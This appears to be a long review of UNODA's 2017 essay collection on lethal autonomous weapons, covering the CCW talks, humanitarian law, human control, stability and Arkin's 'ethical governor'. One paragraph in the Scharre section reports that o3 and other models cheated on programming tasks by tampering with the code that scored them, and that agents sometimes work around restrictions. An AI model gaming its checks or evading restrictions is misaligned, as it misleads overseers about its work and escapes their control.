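# Perspectives on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (UNODA Occasional Papers No. 30, 2017)

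## The volume, its authors and the weapons they had in mind

*Perspectives on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017) is a collection of expert essays about weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Diplomats call these weapons LAWS. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) published the volume as No. 30 in its Occasional Papers series. Its 61 numbered pages contain a foreword, an introduction and five chapters. UNODA announced it on 9 November 2017, four days before governments opened their first formal expert talks on the subject in Geneva.

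The volume opens with a notice that the views are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect those of the UN or its member states. The authors also disagree with one another. Karolina Zawieska, who wrote the chapter on ethics, quotes and rejects an earlier statement about the future of war by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who wrote the preceding chapter.

### The treaty and the talks

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons thought to cause needless suffering to combatants or to strike civilians indiscriminately. UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* explains that the main text contains only general provisions, while the prohibitions are in protocols, which states can add as weapons change. The five protocols so far cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby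 traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. The 1995 laser protocol is the nearest precedent for LAWS because states banned the weapon before anyone had used it.

CCW parties decide by consensus, which Ebo and Prizeman (2026), both UNODA officials, explain in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* as the absence of a formal objection. Consensus is weaker than unanimity, because a state can join it while disliking parts of the text and can put its reservations on the record. But a single objection can stop the text. In their view, the rule has kept militarily significant states in the CCW, including some that see no need for new rules on LAWS, but has also made substantive progress difficult. When the parties stalled over cluster munitions, a group of like-minded states negotiated a ban outside the CCW.

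The CCW took up LAWS in 2013, after a report by Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* lists the three informal meetings of experts that followed, chaired by Ambassador Simon-Michel of France in 2014 and Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany in 2015 and 2016. The first took place from 13 to 16 May 2014, not in April as the volume's introduction states. Attendance rose from 87 states to 90 to 94, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016), a coalition of non-governmental groups that wants a ban. None of the meetings could make binding decisions, but the third had the power to recommend further work and did so.

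In December 2016 the CCW's five-yearly review conference acted on the recommendation. Decision 1 in the UN's *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) set up an open-ended Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which any of the treaty's then 123 parties could attend. The group was to meet for ten days in 2017, with Amandeep Singh Gill of India in the chair. It met for only five because the chair of that year's CCW meeting cancelled the August session for lack of money, as the Arms Control Association's *Money Woes Curtail 'Killer Robot' Talks* (2017) reported. The research institute SIPRI attributed the shortage to states that had not paid their dues and to a UN accounting system that required all the money for a meeting in advance. The group therefore held its first session from 13 to 17 November, and 86 countries attended, according to Teicher's *Nations debate autonomous weapons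 systems* (2025).

Much of what the volume's authors dispute turns on three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes and interprets this law, gives them in plain language in the ICRC's *Main IHL rules governing hostilities* (2017):

- **Distinction.** Attackers must tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and may aim only at the former. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.
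- **Proportionality.** Attackers may not launch an attack if they should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".
- **Precautions.** Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, hold off when the harm would clearly be excessive, and warn civilians where circumstances permit.

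None of the three requires only recognising objects. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian train, which may become a military objective when an army uses it to carry troops and weapons. Detecting a train with a sensor therefore doesn't establish whether it is a military objective, and proportionality requires comparing civilian harm with military advantage before either has occurred.

### Who wrote it, and who did not

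Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, begins the foreword with concerns about who would answer for an attack that a machine carried out, whether people are comfortable handing over decisions about life and death, and whether such weapons would make force easier to use and appeal to unscrupulous armed groups. She writes that no technical barrier to deploying LAWS remains, and that autonomous systems already operate in limited settings far from civilians, such as the open sea. Arguably, a norm stands in the way of weapons that would target people or work in populated places. She detects an "emergent consensus" in the informal meetings that states should not *entirely* delegate the selection and engagement of targets to machines. This formula is weak, because a government could accept it and still automate nearly everything.

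Gill was about to chair the GGE when he wrote the introduction. He calls the CCW ideally suited to the problem and praises its balance between military necessity and humanitarian concern. He suggests that the new element this time may be the prospect of people losing control over the waging of war, with the weapon fusing with its wielder. He describes the volume as a "toolkit" for policy makers and says it cannot claim to be exhaustive or to represent the views of UN members. In the near term, he wants GGE delegates to get an accurate picture of the technology and its military uses, and to reach a common understanding of concepts, including "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgement", two competing phrases for the part people should keep in the use of force. Policy options could wait for the next stage.

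Each of the five chapters has one author and covers one discipline. Neil Davison, a scientific and policy adviser in the ICRC's legal division, wrote on law. Paul Scharre, a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote on security and arms control. Arkin taught at the Georgia Institute of Technology's School of Interactive Computing, and Zawieska worked at the Industrial Research Institute for Automation and Measurements. Ajey Lele, a retired air force group captain at the Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses in New Delhi, wrote the military chapter.

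That list has large gaps. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was the most visible and outspoken group at the November session, according to Teicher, but it has no chapter. Its position was well known by then. Human Rights Watch (2016), one of its founders, had asked CCW states for a pre-emptive prohibition in the form of a new Protocol VI, and by mid-2017 nineteen countries had endorsed a ban. No contributor argues the campaign's case, though Arkin and Zawieska both cite Human Rights Watch's 2012 report on "killer robots", and Scharre examines the conditions under which past bans held or failed.

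The military powers are almost as poorly represented. No serving officer or defence official contributed, and none of the authors worked at an institution in Russia, China, Israel, Britain or France. The two who worked in the United States were at a university and a think tank. The "military perspective" therefore comes entirely from one retired officer, whose chapter surveys weapons from the outside and shares no inside information, if he had any.

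### Three definitions

A footnote to the foreword states that no internationally agreed definition of LAWS exists and that each contributor uses their own. Scharre gives no formal definition but works from the idea that people have delegated decisions about lethal force to the machine. The other three contributors who define the term do so as follows.

| Author | What makes a weapon autonomous | Existing weapons the author names |
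|---|---|---|
| Davison | It can select and attack targets without human intervention | Missile and rocket defences, vehicle "active protection" systems, some missiles and torpedoes, loitering munitions, some sentry guns |
| Arkin | It can attack a selected target with no human initiation or confirmation | Close-in ship defences, anti-submarine weapons, cruise missiles, surface-to-air and fire-and-forget missiles, mines |
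| Lele | It identifies and attacks a target without human intervention | "Fire-and-forget" systems in general; as "fully" autonomous, only defences against rockets, missiles and aircraft |

Davison's definition is deliberately broad. It covers any weapon with autonomy in its "critical functions", lawful or not, because he wants all of them considered before anyone asks where the limits should fall. Arkin takes his wording from a 2008 paper by M. Foss and sets aside the philosophical meaning of "autonomy". To a roboticist, he says, the word means only that a person has programmed a machine in advance and left a decision to it. A commander still gives the robot its mission, as with a soldier.

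Mines are hard to classify because a mine does not search for anything and "selects" a victim only in the sense that somebody treads on it. If mines count, armies have had autonomous weapons for generations, and most states have already banned the anti-personnel kind by treaty. A definition that excludes mines has to require the weapon to recognise its target, as Lele's does with the word "identifies". His definition is otherwise almost the same as Davison's, but the list he draws from it differs because he inserts the word "fully" without saying what it adds.

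### Lele's military chapter

Lele begins by saying that war is a last resort, that armies should spare civilians, and that recent conflicts have made sparing them harder by blurring the line between soldiers, armed groups and bystanders. He adds that new weapons change how states fight, after which states rewrite their doctrine, and he asks where autonomous weapons fit.

His answer for 2017 is that they fit in defence. He writes that almost all the autonomous weapons in service guard a point or an area against incoming missiles, and that these respond to threats but cannot launch an attack independently. His reason is that no machine can decide why, when, where and how to start a conflict unless somebody has programmed it to. This confuses whether a machine could start a war with whether it could pick its own targets in a war that people have started, and only the second question is at issue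 in Geneva.

Lele treats three types of system as fully autonomous and fully operational. Israel's Iron Dome, which the United States helped to fund, shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. A battery has three or four launchers with up to 20 interceptors each, according to CSIS's *Iron Dome (Israel)*, and saves ammunition by not firing at rockets that will land in open country. Lele also mentions a naval version, which Israel tested from a moving platform in May 2016. The American THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense) stops short- and medium-range ballistic missiles. In his account, a satellite detects the heat of a launch and sends a warning to the ground, and once the threat is confirmed, a command puts the weapon into active mode. A long-range radar then tracks the missile and refines its predicted path, and the best-placed battery fires. He reports a 100 per cent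 success rate in intercept tests. He mentions the S-400, an anti-aircraft system, but doesn't describe it.

He adds to these the close-in weapon systems that all major navies carry. They are a ship's last line of defence and consist of either a fast-firing rotary cannon on a turning mount or a missile launcher, with radar to guide the fire. Armies can use them on land to protect bases from shells and rockets.

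The rest of his survey concerns weapons that stop short of full autonomy, in his view, or might one day reach it:

- SWORDS, an armed American ground robot deployed in Afghanistan to find and disable improvised bombs. A soldier operates it remotely, but Lele thinks engineers could build something similar that fires without human oversight, and he would class that as an offensive LAWS.
- The Harop, an Israeli loitering munition, meaning a drone that circles over an area and then crashes into its target. It can stay up for as long as six hours and homes in on radio emissions by itself.
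- The SGR-1, a sentry robot made by Samsung Techwin, which South Korea has used along its border with the North. It detects targets at about 3.5 km, and a human operator gives the order to fire.
- Perdix, an American project for swarms of 20 or more small drones that make decisions collectively and reorganise themselves when some drop out. Their autonomy covers navigation and leaves target selection alone.
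- Weapons in space that could strike satellites or the ground, which in 2017 existed on drawing boards at most.

He concludes cautiously that autonomy comes in degrees, that states will develop countermeasures and then counters to those, and that militaries that want to keep such weapons will have to deal with the legal, arms control and moral objections. He says militaries should keep the weapons under "effective control" and decide which settings to deploy them in and how much autonomy to allow each time. He does not say what effective control would consist of.

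### Testing the survey

The Harop, an offensive weapon, contradicts the claim that only defensive systems are fully autonomous. Lele says it flies out, waits for a signal and attacks the source without help, which meets every part of his definition of LAWS. Yet he leaves it off his list of fully autonomous weapons and gives no reason. Human control over where it is launched and what sort of emission it seeks would not justify the omission, because a person also decides where to put an Iron Dome battery and what it should shoot at, and Iron Dome is on the list. Lele also says that today's LAWS are mostly fire-and-forget systems, which further weakens the claim, since armed forces use fire-and-forget missiles to attack. Davison counts loitering munitions and Arkin counts cruise missiles, and both are better guides than Lele on this point. A ban based on Lele's list would outlaw Iron Dome but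 still allow the Harop.

Lele also writes that, to his knowledge, nobody had designed a weapon that could decide on its own to engage a human target. But the S-400 is built to shoot down aircraft, and many aircraft have people in them. If it is as autonomous as he says, a machine that can decide to kill a pilot was already in service. His claim therefore holds only for weapons that target people directly, and the volume gives some reason to doubt even that. Davison includes some sentry weapons among those that can select and attack targets unaided, while Lele says of the SGR-1 only that a human *currently* gives the order.

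Later events have weakened the claim without clearly refuting it. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya wrote that drones and loitering munitions, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, had pursued retreating fighters the year before. It described the munitions as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but did not show that any of them had selected a human target on its own. The evidence is clearer for weapons that fire at objects. Defense One (2025) reported that the Phalanx, the close-in gun on US Navy ships, detects fast incoming objects by radar and shoots at them without human permission or input. It also reported pressure to extend such automation, because ever-larger drone swarms are driving American forces to use expensive missiles against them.

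The Phalanx can therefore be called "fully autonomous", but Iron Dome probably cannot, at least in ordinary use. Its computer evaluates more than 800 possible intercepts for each incoming rocket within a few seconds, suggests the best one and then sends a request to the operator, according to Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated*. A press feature reposted on a blog, Bayou Renaissance Man's *At bleeding edge of anti missile warfare* (2017), describes young Israeli soldiers approving Iron Dome, Patriot and Arrow launches with only seconds to decide. That is a weak source, but it agrees with the technical account. Davison describes a looser arrangement for some rocket and mortar defences, in which the operator can view the projectile on a screen and cancel the shot.

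THAAD is harder to classify. Defense Industry Daily lists a "fully autonomous launcher mode" alongside centralised and decentralised modes, but this may mean only that a launcher can work apart from the wider network. The US Missile Defense Agency says that the fire control unit "plans and executes intercept solutions" but does not say who, if anyone, approves them. Lele describes a sequence that includes confirming the threat and sending a command, but he never says whether a person or a machine does this.

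Drone Wars' *Meaning-less Human Control* argues, as its title suggests, that a person's approval means little when it takes a few seconds and rests on what the computer has just proposed. The study looks at operators in air defence, and its cases include Iran Air Flight 655 and Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, airliners that air defence crews shot down in 1988 and 2014.

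## The case for human control: law and stability

Two chapters of the UNODA volume examine what people would need to have more than nominal control over autonomous weapons. Davison asks what commanders need in order to obey the law of war, while Scharre draws on the study of nuclear crises to ask what leaders need in order to avoid unwanted wars and stop those they are already fighting. Both arguments point towards limits on what states delegate to machines, though neither author calls for a ban.

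### Legal duties belong to people

Davison's core argument is that the law already limits how autonomous a weapon may be, even though no treaty on the conduct of war deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions bind the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. Those people cannot transfer their duties, or accountability for breaking them, to a machine or a computer program, so they have to choose and use weapons in ways that leave them able to make the legal judgements themselves.

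A gunner cannot control an artillery shell after firing it, but knows roughly where and when it will land and can check beforehand who is there. A commander who sends a weapon to search a wide area for hours, without supervision or a communication link, does not know where or when it will strike. Davison questions whether that commander can ensure distinction, judge proportionality or take precautions if circumstances change. On this account, the law mostly requires knowledge, and control matters because it reduces how much the commander has to know in advance.

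Davison identifies three stages at which people can exercise control. During development, engineers design the weapon and test it in realistic conditions, and the military writes limits on its use into the instructions. At activation, a commander or operator decides to use it, either for one attack or against a general threat, such as rocket fire, over some period. That person must understand the weapon and its surroundings, especially any risk to civilians. During operation, a supervisor with a two-way link can change what the weapon may attack or cancel an attack. Davison requires control during operation only where control at the earlier stages is not enough to keep the weapon within the law. Under his scheme, an unsupervised weapon could therefore be lawful if its makers had tested it well enough and its users had restricted it tightly enough.

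Users confine a weapon through seven "operational parameters". Davison contrasts existing rocket defences with a mobile weapon that searches without supervision. Comparing typical examples on all seven shows how far apart they are:

| Parameter | Supervised rocket defence | Unsupervised weapon searching for hours |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Stop incoming rockets | Find and attack targets, perhaps of several kinds |
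| Type of target | Rockets and shells, which are always military | Vehicles that may resemble civilian ones |
| Force and munitions | An interceptor that explodes in the air | A warhead that explodes on the ground, near whoever is there |
| Environment | A known sector of sky | Ground that the user has not seen since launch |
| Mobility | Fixed in place | Moves over a wide area |
| Time frame | Short periods of alert | Hours |
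| Supervision | An operator can cancel the shot | None |

Suppose the second weapon looks for army trucks. The commander launches it at noon over a road that only soldiers are using, and two hours later families fleeing in similar trucks drive along the same road. The commander's judgement was sound at noon but is now wrong, and nobody can correct it. A supervisor would help, but so would changing other parameters. A weapon that recognises only one type of warship, in a closed-off stretch of sea, for half an hour, might not need a supervisor at all. Because strict limits on some parameters can make up for looser limits on others, Davison's list is more useful to a military planner than a general demand for control. But he does not say how many hours are too many or how large an area is too large, and leaves states to settle that.

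### Testing, conscience and blame

Davison distinguishes two qualities that a weapon needs, predictability and reliability. Predictability is knowing how the weapon will function in given circumstances and what effects will result. Reliability is knowing how consistently it works as intended. A landmine can be highly reliable, exploding almost every time somebody steps on it, but unpredictable because nobody knows who that will be.

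Both qualities matter for legal reviews of new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the protocol to check whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. With an autonomous weapon, the commander judges the lawfulness of an attack earlier than usual, so Davison wants reviewers to demand very high confidence that the weapon will behave as expected in every foreseeable use. He doubts that weapons that set their own goals or learn in the field could pass, since they would arguably be "inherently unpredictable".

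Davison also makes an argument that doesn't depend on whether a weapon can obey the rules. In cases that treaties don't cover, the Martens Clause, a provision in the same protocol, keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Nobody can therefore assume that something is allowed because no treaty forbids it. Davison sees "deep discomfort" in the public conscience about weapons beyond human control, but his evidence for this is thin. He cites an earlier ICRC statement and two open letters organised by the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the risks of AI. These show what campaigners and specialists thought but are weak evidence of wider public opinion.

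He finds less of a gap in accountability than critics of these weapons often do. A state is responsible for violations that its forces commit with an autonomous weapon, and for using one that it has not properly tested or reviewed. Individuals are harder to convict, because serious violations generally require knowledge or intent. A programmer may know nothing about the battle in which the weapon later goes wrong, and a commander may not know where or when it will strike. But a programmer who deliberately builds in unlawful behaviour would be criminally liable, as would a commander who activates a weapon that cannot function lawfully in that setting. A commander who activates a weapon without being able to predict its effects may be liable for recklessness. Manufacturers might face product liability claims.

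If everyone was careful and the weapon still killed civilians, nobody has committed a crime, just as nobody has when an ordinary missile malfunctions. The worry about autonomous weapons is that such cases could become common, with each person in the chain able to say truthfully that they did not foresee the result. Davison's demand for predictability would make these cases rarer, because a commander who has to understand the weapon before using it has less excuse for not foreseeing what it does.

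### Three phrases for the human part

Davison reports general agreement among CCW states that people must retain "meaningful" or "effective" human control, or "appropriate levels of human judgement", over weapons and the use of force. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, favours "meaningful" human control. In a statement to the GGE in March 2026, it described an adequate understanding of a weapon's effects as a key component of such control. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgement", a phrase from a 2012 Pentagon directive. Within the volume, Lele uses "effective control".

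"Control" suggests a continuing hold over the weapon, while "judgement" can be complete once a commander has decided to launch it. "Appropriate" sets no minimum, since very little might be appropriate in some cases. "Meaningful" at least implies that token involvement is not enough, but somebody still has to define how much involvement is.

The phrase "meaningful human control" is prominent in the debate, but no contributor to the volume argues that it is better than the alternatives. Gill and Zawieska use it only in passing. Davison mentions it alongside competing terms, then uses "human control" and spells out its components. Scharre told the GGE during its first session that the choice of phrase mattered less than the reasons behind it. He urged states to ask which decisions in war need human judgement and why, since technology changes and people do not (Scharre 2017, *Remarks by Paul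 Scharre to the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts*).

### Whether existing law is enough

The United States has argued that the law of war doesn't need a separate requirement of human control. In a working paper for the GGE's 2018 session, it said the aim should be for weapons to do what commanders and operators intend. Automation can help with this. For example, a guided missile is more accurate than an unguided one, although nobody steers it after launch. A person who approves every strike by reflex controls the weapon but exercises hardly any judgement. On this view, the existing rules are enough when combined with testing, training and legal review, and a new rule about control might forbid weapons that would spare civilians.

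Davison agrees with much of this. He also derives his limits from existing law, and his scheme allows a good deal of automation. If he is right, a treaty requiring human control would repeat what the law already requires. But states disagree about what the law requires, which is a problem for the American reply. Afina (2025), in *Regional Perspectives on the Application of International Humanitarian Law*, reported on consultations that UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, held in The Hague, Brasília, Pretoria and Singapore. After a decade of talks, it was still unclear how the law applies to these weapons. Two armies could each follow the law as they understood it and reach opposite conclusions about the weapon that searches for trucks. A treaty could settle that disagreement even if it added no new principles.

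### From limits in principle to proposed bans

In 2017 Davison urged states to decide where the limits on autonomous weapons should fall but proposed none himself. The ICRC began proposing specific limits in 2021, and its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) sets out the legal case in detail. The paper treats each strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, because nobody can make the legal assessment after that. At activation, the user must therefore ensure that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, wherever and whenever it occurs. Few weapons could meet that standard without tight limits.

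The ICRC wants a treaty that bans two kinds of weapons. The first is weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, which would probably include those that keep learning after activation. The second is weapons that target people directly. A person's legal status can change within seconds, and a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one about to fire it. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since some states regard it as surrender and others as a request to talk.

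The treaty would allow all other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and only where no civilians are present. It would also limit the area, duration and scale of their use, and require that people can supervise them and switch them off. Most of these restrictions turn Davison's parameters into rules. Many autonomous weapons would remain lawful, and the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) states that the aim is not to ban them all.

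The argument for protecting people has a weak point, because the ICRC would let an autonomous weapon attack a tank even though its crew can also try to surrender. The proposed line makes more sense as a judgement about risk, because sensors can recognise tanks more easily than they can recognise which people are lawful targets. Better sensors might eventually weaken that case too, but they would not remove the risk, raised in the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), that weapons built to target people could spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. The paper supported the GGE's latest draft, including its requirement of "human judgement and control", as a basis for negotiations, but asked states to add the ban on anti-personnel weapons and restore the restriction to objects that are military by nature.

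The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued on 18 November during the CCW review conference, warned that states must act "to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force", a phrase the ICRC's own adviser had barely used nine years earlier. The conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). On 24 November the ICRC's president told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put fighting beyond the limits of human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*). On 3 December *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the ICRC's law blog, called for a return to the ban on anti-personnel systems.

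### Scharre on control over war itself

Scharre's concern would remain even if every attack were lawful. He uses the Cold War idea of stability. First-strike stability means that neither side gains by attacking first. Nuclear powers improved it by putting missiles on submarines and mobile launchers, which an enemy could not easily find and destroy. Crisis stability means that accidents, false alarms and misunderstandings are unlikely to start a war. Hotlines between leaders improve it. Stability also requires that leaders can control how far a war escalates and can end it. Destroying an enemy's communications, for instance, may win a battle but can leave the enemy's leaders unable to order their troops to stop.

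Delegating a task can increase control over the outcome. A thermostat that switches the heating on at night makes the house more likely to be warm in the morning, and a car that brakes by itself does what the driver would have wanted. Scharre suggests that autonomous weapons might similarly give leaders more control over their forces in a crisis, because machines do exactly what their programmers told them to do, unlike people, who sometimes disobey.

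The drawback is that a machine will also do this when the instructions no longer fit the situation. Scharre calls such systems "brittle", and his examples of the alternative are two Soviet officers. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov received satellite warnings of an American missile attack and disregarded them, because a surprise attack made no sense in the wider context. In 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Vasili Arkhipov refused to authorise a nuclear torpedo against American ships that were harassing his submarine, although its commander had ordered the launch. (Accounts of how close the crew came to firing differ.)

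These cases show that human judgement can prevent a disaster, but not how often it does. People under pressure have also made things worse, as the crew that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 did. A fair comparison would count both kinds of case, and Scharre doesn't attempt one. The cases still support a more modest version of his point, that having a person in the chain of command adds one more chance to stop a mistaken order.

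One premise of Scharre's argument is out of date. He wrote that machines could not understand human intent, "at least given the current state of artificial intelligence". Language models now routinely work out what a user wants from vague instructions, but they do not always act on it. In June 2025 METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 and other leading models had cheated on programming tasks, for example by tampering with the code that measured their results. METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour fitted the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. The AI agents of 2026 are far more capable, but they still sometimes work around a restriction when they should stop.

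So the problem is now partly whether a machine is dependable, rather than whether it understands. For simpler weapons, understanding is still the problem, since a munition that homes in on radar signals has no grasp of why its commander launched it. But a weapon that understood its purpose well enough to depart from an order, as Arkhipov valuably did, would be harder to predict. Davison's legal case depends on predictability, and the ICRC warns that AI which can respond differently to the same input makes weapons much less predictable. A lawyer reviewing the weapon would therefore have to reject some of the flexibility that Scharre finds lacking in machines.

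Scharre's other arguments apply regardless of what machines understand. In August 1940, several German bombers lost their way in the dark and bombed London by mistake. Britain retaliated against Berlin, and Germany responded with the Blitz. That human error involved only a few aircraft, but autonomous weapons of one type would all run the same software, so one fault or successful hack could affect many of them at once. Each might go on attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition.

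Leaders might also be unable to recall such weapons. Communication under water is difficult, and deep in enemy territory a radio link can reveal a weapon's position, so autonomy is often most useful on missions where nobody can reach the weapon. Some weapons could therefore keep fighting after a war had formally ended. The Pentagon's directive partly addresses this by requiring weapons to finish an engagement within the time their commander intended, or else to break it off or ask for further instructions. If the software worked, this would limit how long a weapon that had lost contact stayed dangerous.

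Scharre's last argument is about speed. More than 30 countries already use automation to stop rockets and missiles that are too fast or too numerous for human operators. He thinks this probably helps stability, because good defences make a first strike less rewarding. But if both sides used autonomous weapons to attack, combat could become faster than human decision-making, and neither side could safely slow down alone. Leaders would then lose the time they need to step back and look for a way out. He adds that this could happen even with people "technically in control", if they no longer felt able to stop and think. Requiring a human to approve each attack would therefore not solve the problem, because that person would be under the same pressure to hurry.

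## Whether machines could fight more ethically than soldiers

Davison and Scharre treat human judgement as something to protect, while Ronald Arkin's chapter in the UNODA volume focuses more on how it fails. Arkin says that people in battle misread what they see, lose their tempers and break the rules, and he thinks robots might one day do better. Karolina Zawieska rejects this way of thinking and cites Arkin's 2009 book as one example of it.

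### Arkin's six reasons

Arkin does not claim that the robots of 2017 could outperform soldiers. He expects that future ones may, for six reasons:

- A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target, even if that means its own destruction.
- Its sensors may eventually suit a battlefield better than human eyes and ears.
- It has no anger or fear to cloud its judgement.
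- Engineers can design it to avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin cites this as a probable factor when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655.
- It can combine information from many sources faster than a person can before using force.
- In a mixed team, it could monitor everybody's conduct and report violations, and its presence alone might deter some.

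Only some of these are reasons to let a machine decide. Someone flying a drone from another continent is also out of danger, and can use the same sensors and the same software for combining information. An unarmed robot with a camera could report misconduct. The remaining reasons concern emotion, scenario fulfilment and speed, and Scharre's chapter gives grounds for counting speed as a danger.

### The ethical governor

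Arkin tried to build restraint into a weapon with software called the ethical governor, named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The software sits between the part of a robot that proposes actions and the part that carries them out. It can allow a proposed attack, change the weapon or aim, or block the attack, but it does not look for targets.

People first have to write the rules as logical conditions. Prohibitions come from the law of war and from the rules of engagement, which set out when a force may fire on a particular mission. Obligations come from the human commander, for example an order to attack enemy convoys. If the prohibitions are F₁ to Fₘ and the obligations are O₁ to Oₙ, the governor can permit an attack only when

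not (F₁ or F₂ or … or Fₘ), and (O₁ or O₂ or … or Oₙ).

In words, no prohibition may apply and at least one obligation must. If neither kind of rule applies, the robot does not fire. Arkin and two colleagues built a prototype and tried it out on a simulated drone in 2009. It worked as follows:

1. The drone's control software identifies a target and proposes an attack.
2. The governor converts sensor readings and mission data into statements such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
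3. It checks the prohibitions. If any of them applies, it blocks the attack and sends the operator the reason.
4. It looks for an obligation, and blocks the attack if there is none.
5. It searches the available weapons and release points for a combination that would probably destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings. The harm it may accept depends on the target's military importance, on a scale from 1 to 5. At 1 it may accept none, and at 5 it may accept a great deal. If no combination qualifies, it blocks the attack.

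In one test, the drone found an enemy convoy inside a zone where it was allowed to attack. There was a hospital just to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. No prohibition ruled out an attack, and the drone's orders required one, so the governor compared weapons. The team had assumed that a Hellfire missile had a 20 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy and a 500-pound bomb had a 90 per cent chance. From some release points the bomb would have damaged the hospital, which the law forbids. From others it would have damaged the apartment building, and the convoy was not important enough to justify that. The governor chose a point that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi.

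In another test, the drone found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark.

### What the governor takes for granted

These tests showed that the software applied its rules as written, but not that a drone could tell a convoy from a line of civilian trucks. Arkin's team assumed accurate recognition, which they called a major assumption. The weapon figures and the limits on acceptable harm were also hypothetical.

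Recognition has improved a great deal since 2009, but it now depends on machine learning. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the American AI policy group ARI, contrasts machine-learning systems with older air defences such as Patriot. Engineers can trace why a Patriot's fixed rules produced a given result, even after an accident, but they cannot reliably predict how a trained system will behave in conditions unlike those it trained on. A modern governor would probably have to apply traceable rules to labels from a trained system. If that system labelled an ambulance as an army truck, the governor would apply the rules for army trucks to the ambulance.

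Coding a rule can also change it. The written rule behind the funeral decision forbids attacks on cultural property, such as religious buildings and monuments. The coded version forbids attacking any identified target near a cultural landmark, and somebody had to decide what distance counts as near. The coded rule is stricter and perhaps more humane, but an enemy who learned of it could shelter in cemeteries.

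Arkin admits to such difficulties and lists four. Ethical rules are abstract, their terms are imprecise and change meaning with context, it may be unclear what action they require even when they plainly apply, and they often conflict with no obvious way to decide which takes priority. Proportionality has most of these problems. The governor can compare expected harm with a limit, but the law does not give that limit as a number, so a person has to set it.

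The other prototypes in his survey had less to do with combat. They included undersea vehicles that avoided forbidden areas during a search, formally verified rules for civilian drones, a care robot for the elderly, and small humanoid robots with software that predicted the consequences of their actions.

Some critics want engineers to refuse to work on the ethical governor, which they regard as a smokescreen that makes autonomous weapons look legitimate. The philosopher Peter Asaro, vice-chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, has a different objection. He told The New Republic that ethics "isn't quantitative", because people develop moral character over a lifetime, partly by making poor decisions and learning from them. That is a good reason not to call the software ethical, but a weaker reason to think it would fail, since blocking an unlawful attack doesn't require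 moral character.

### From building ethics software to measuring it

In 2017 Arkin thought that ethics software might eventually be usable in battle but was "likely a decade or two away", or between 2027 and 2037. At the end of 2026 the research is still done largely in simulation, and much of it has moved from building such software to measuring how weapons behave.

The main American effort is ASIMOV, a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA awarded seven contracts to develop ways of scoring how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to carry it out (DARPA 2024). ASIMOV does not build weapons or design their algorithms. Its manager said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." Rebecca Crootof, a law professor who was a visiting scholar at DARPA, told The New Republic that it would be useful to show more definitively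 whether a computer can capture ethics.

Arkin is now part of this work. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an undated paper from 2024 or later that he wrote with Wagner and others, including two co-authors from Lockheed Martin, proposes a score with a number and optional letters. Zero means that the proposed use is illegal, 1 means that it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mean that it improves on that minimum. The letters stand for ethical qualities beyond what the law requires, such as honour or a deliberate effort to reduce civilian harm. The paper illustrates the method with the same convoy, between the same hospital, apartment building and taxi, but reports no results.

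In 2017 Arkin concentrated on whether robots could obey the laws of war, but he and his colleagues now write that those laws leave out some ethical concerns. For instance, it may be legal to shoot a child soldier who is attacking, but a soldier might look for another way to respond. Lawful killing may also create the next generation of enemies.

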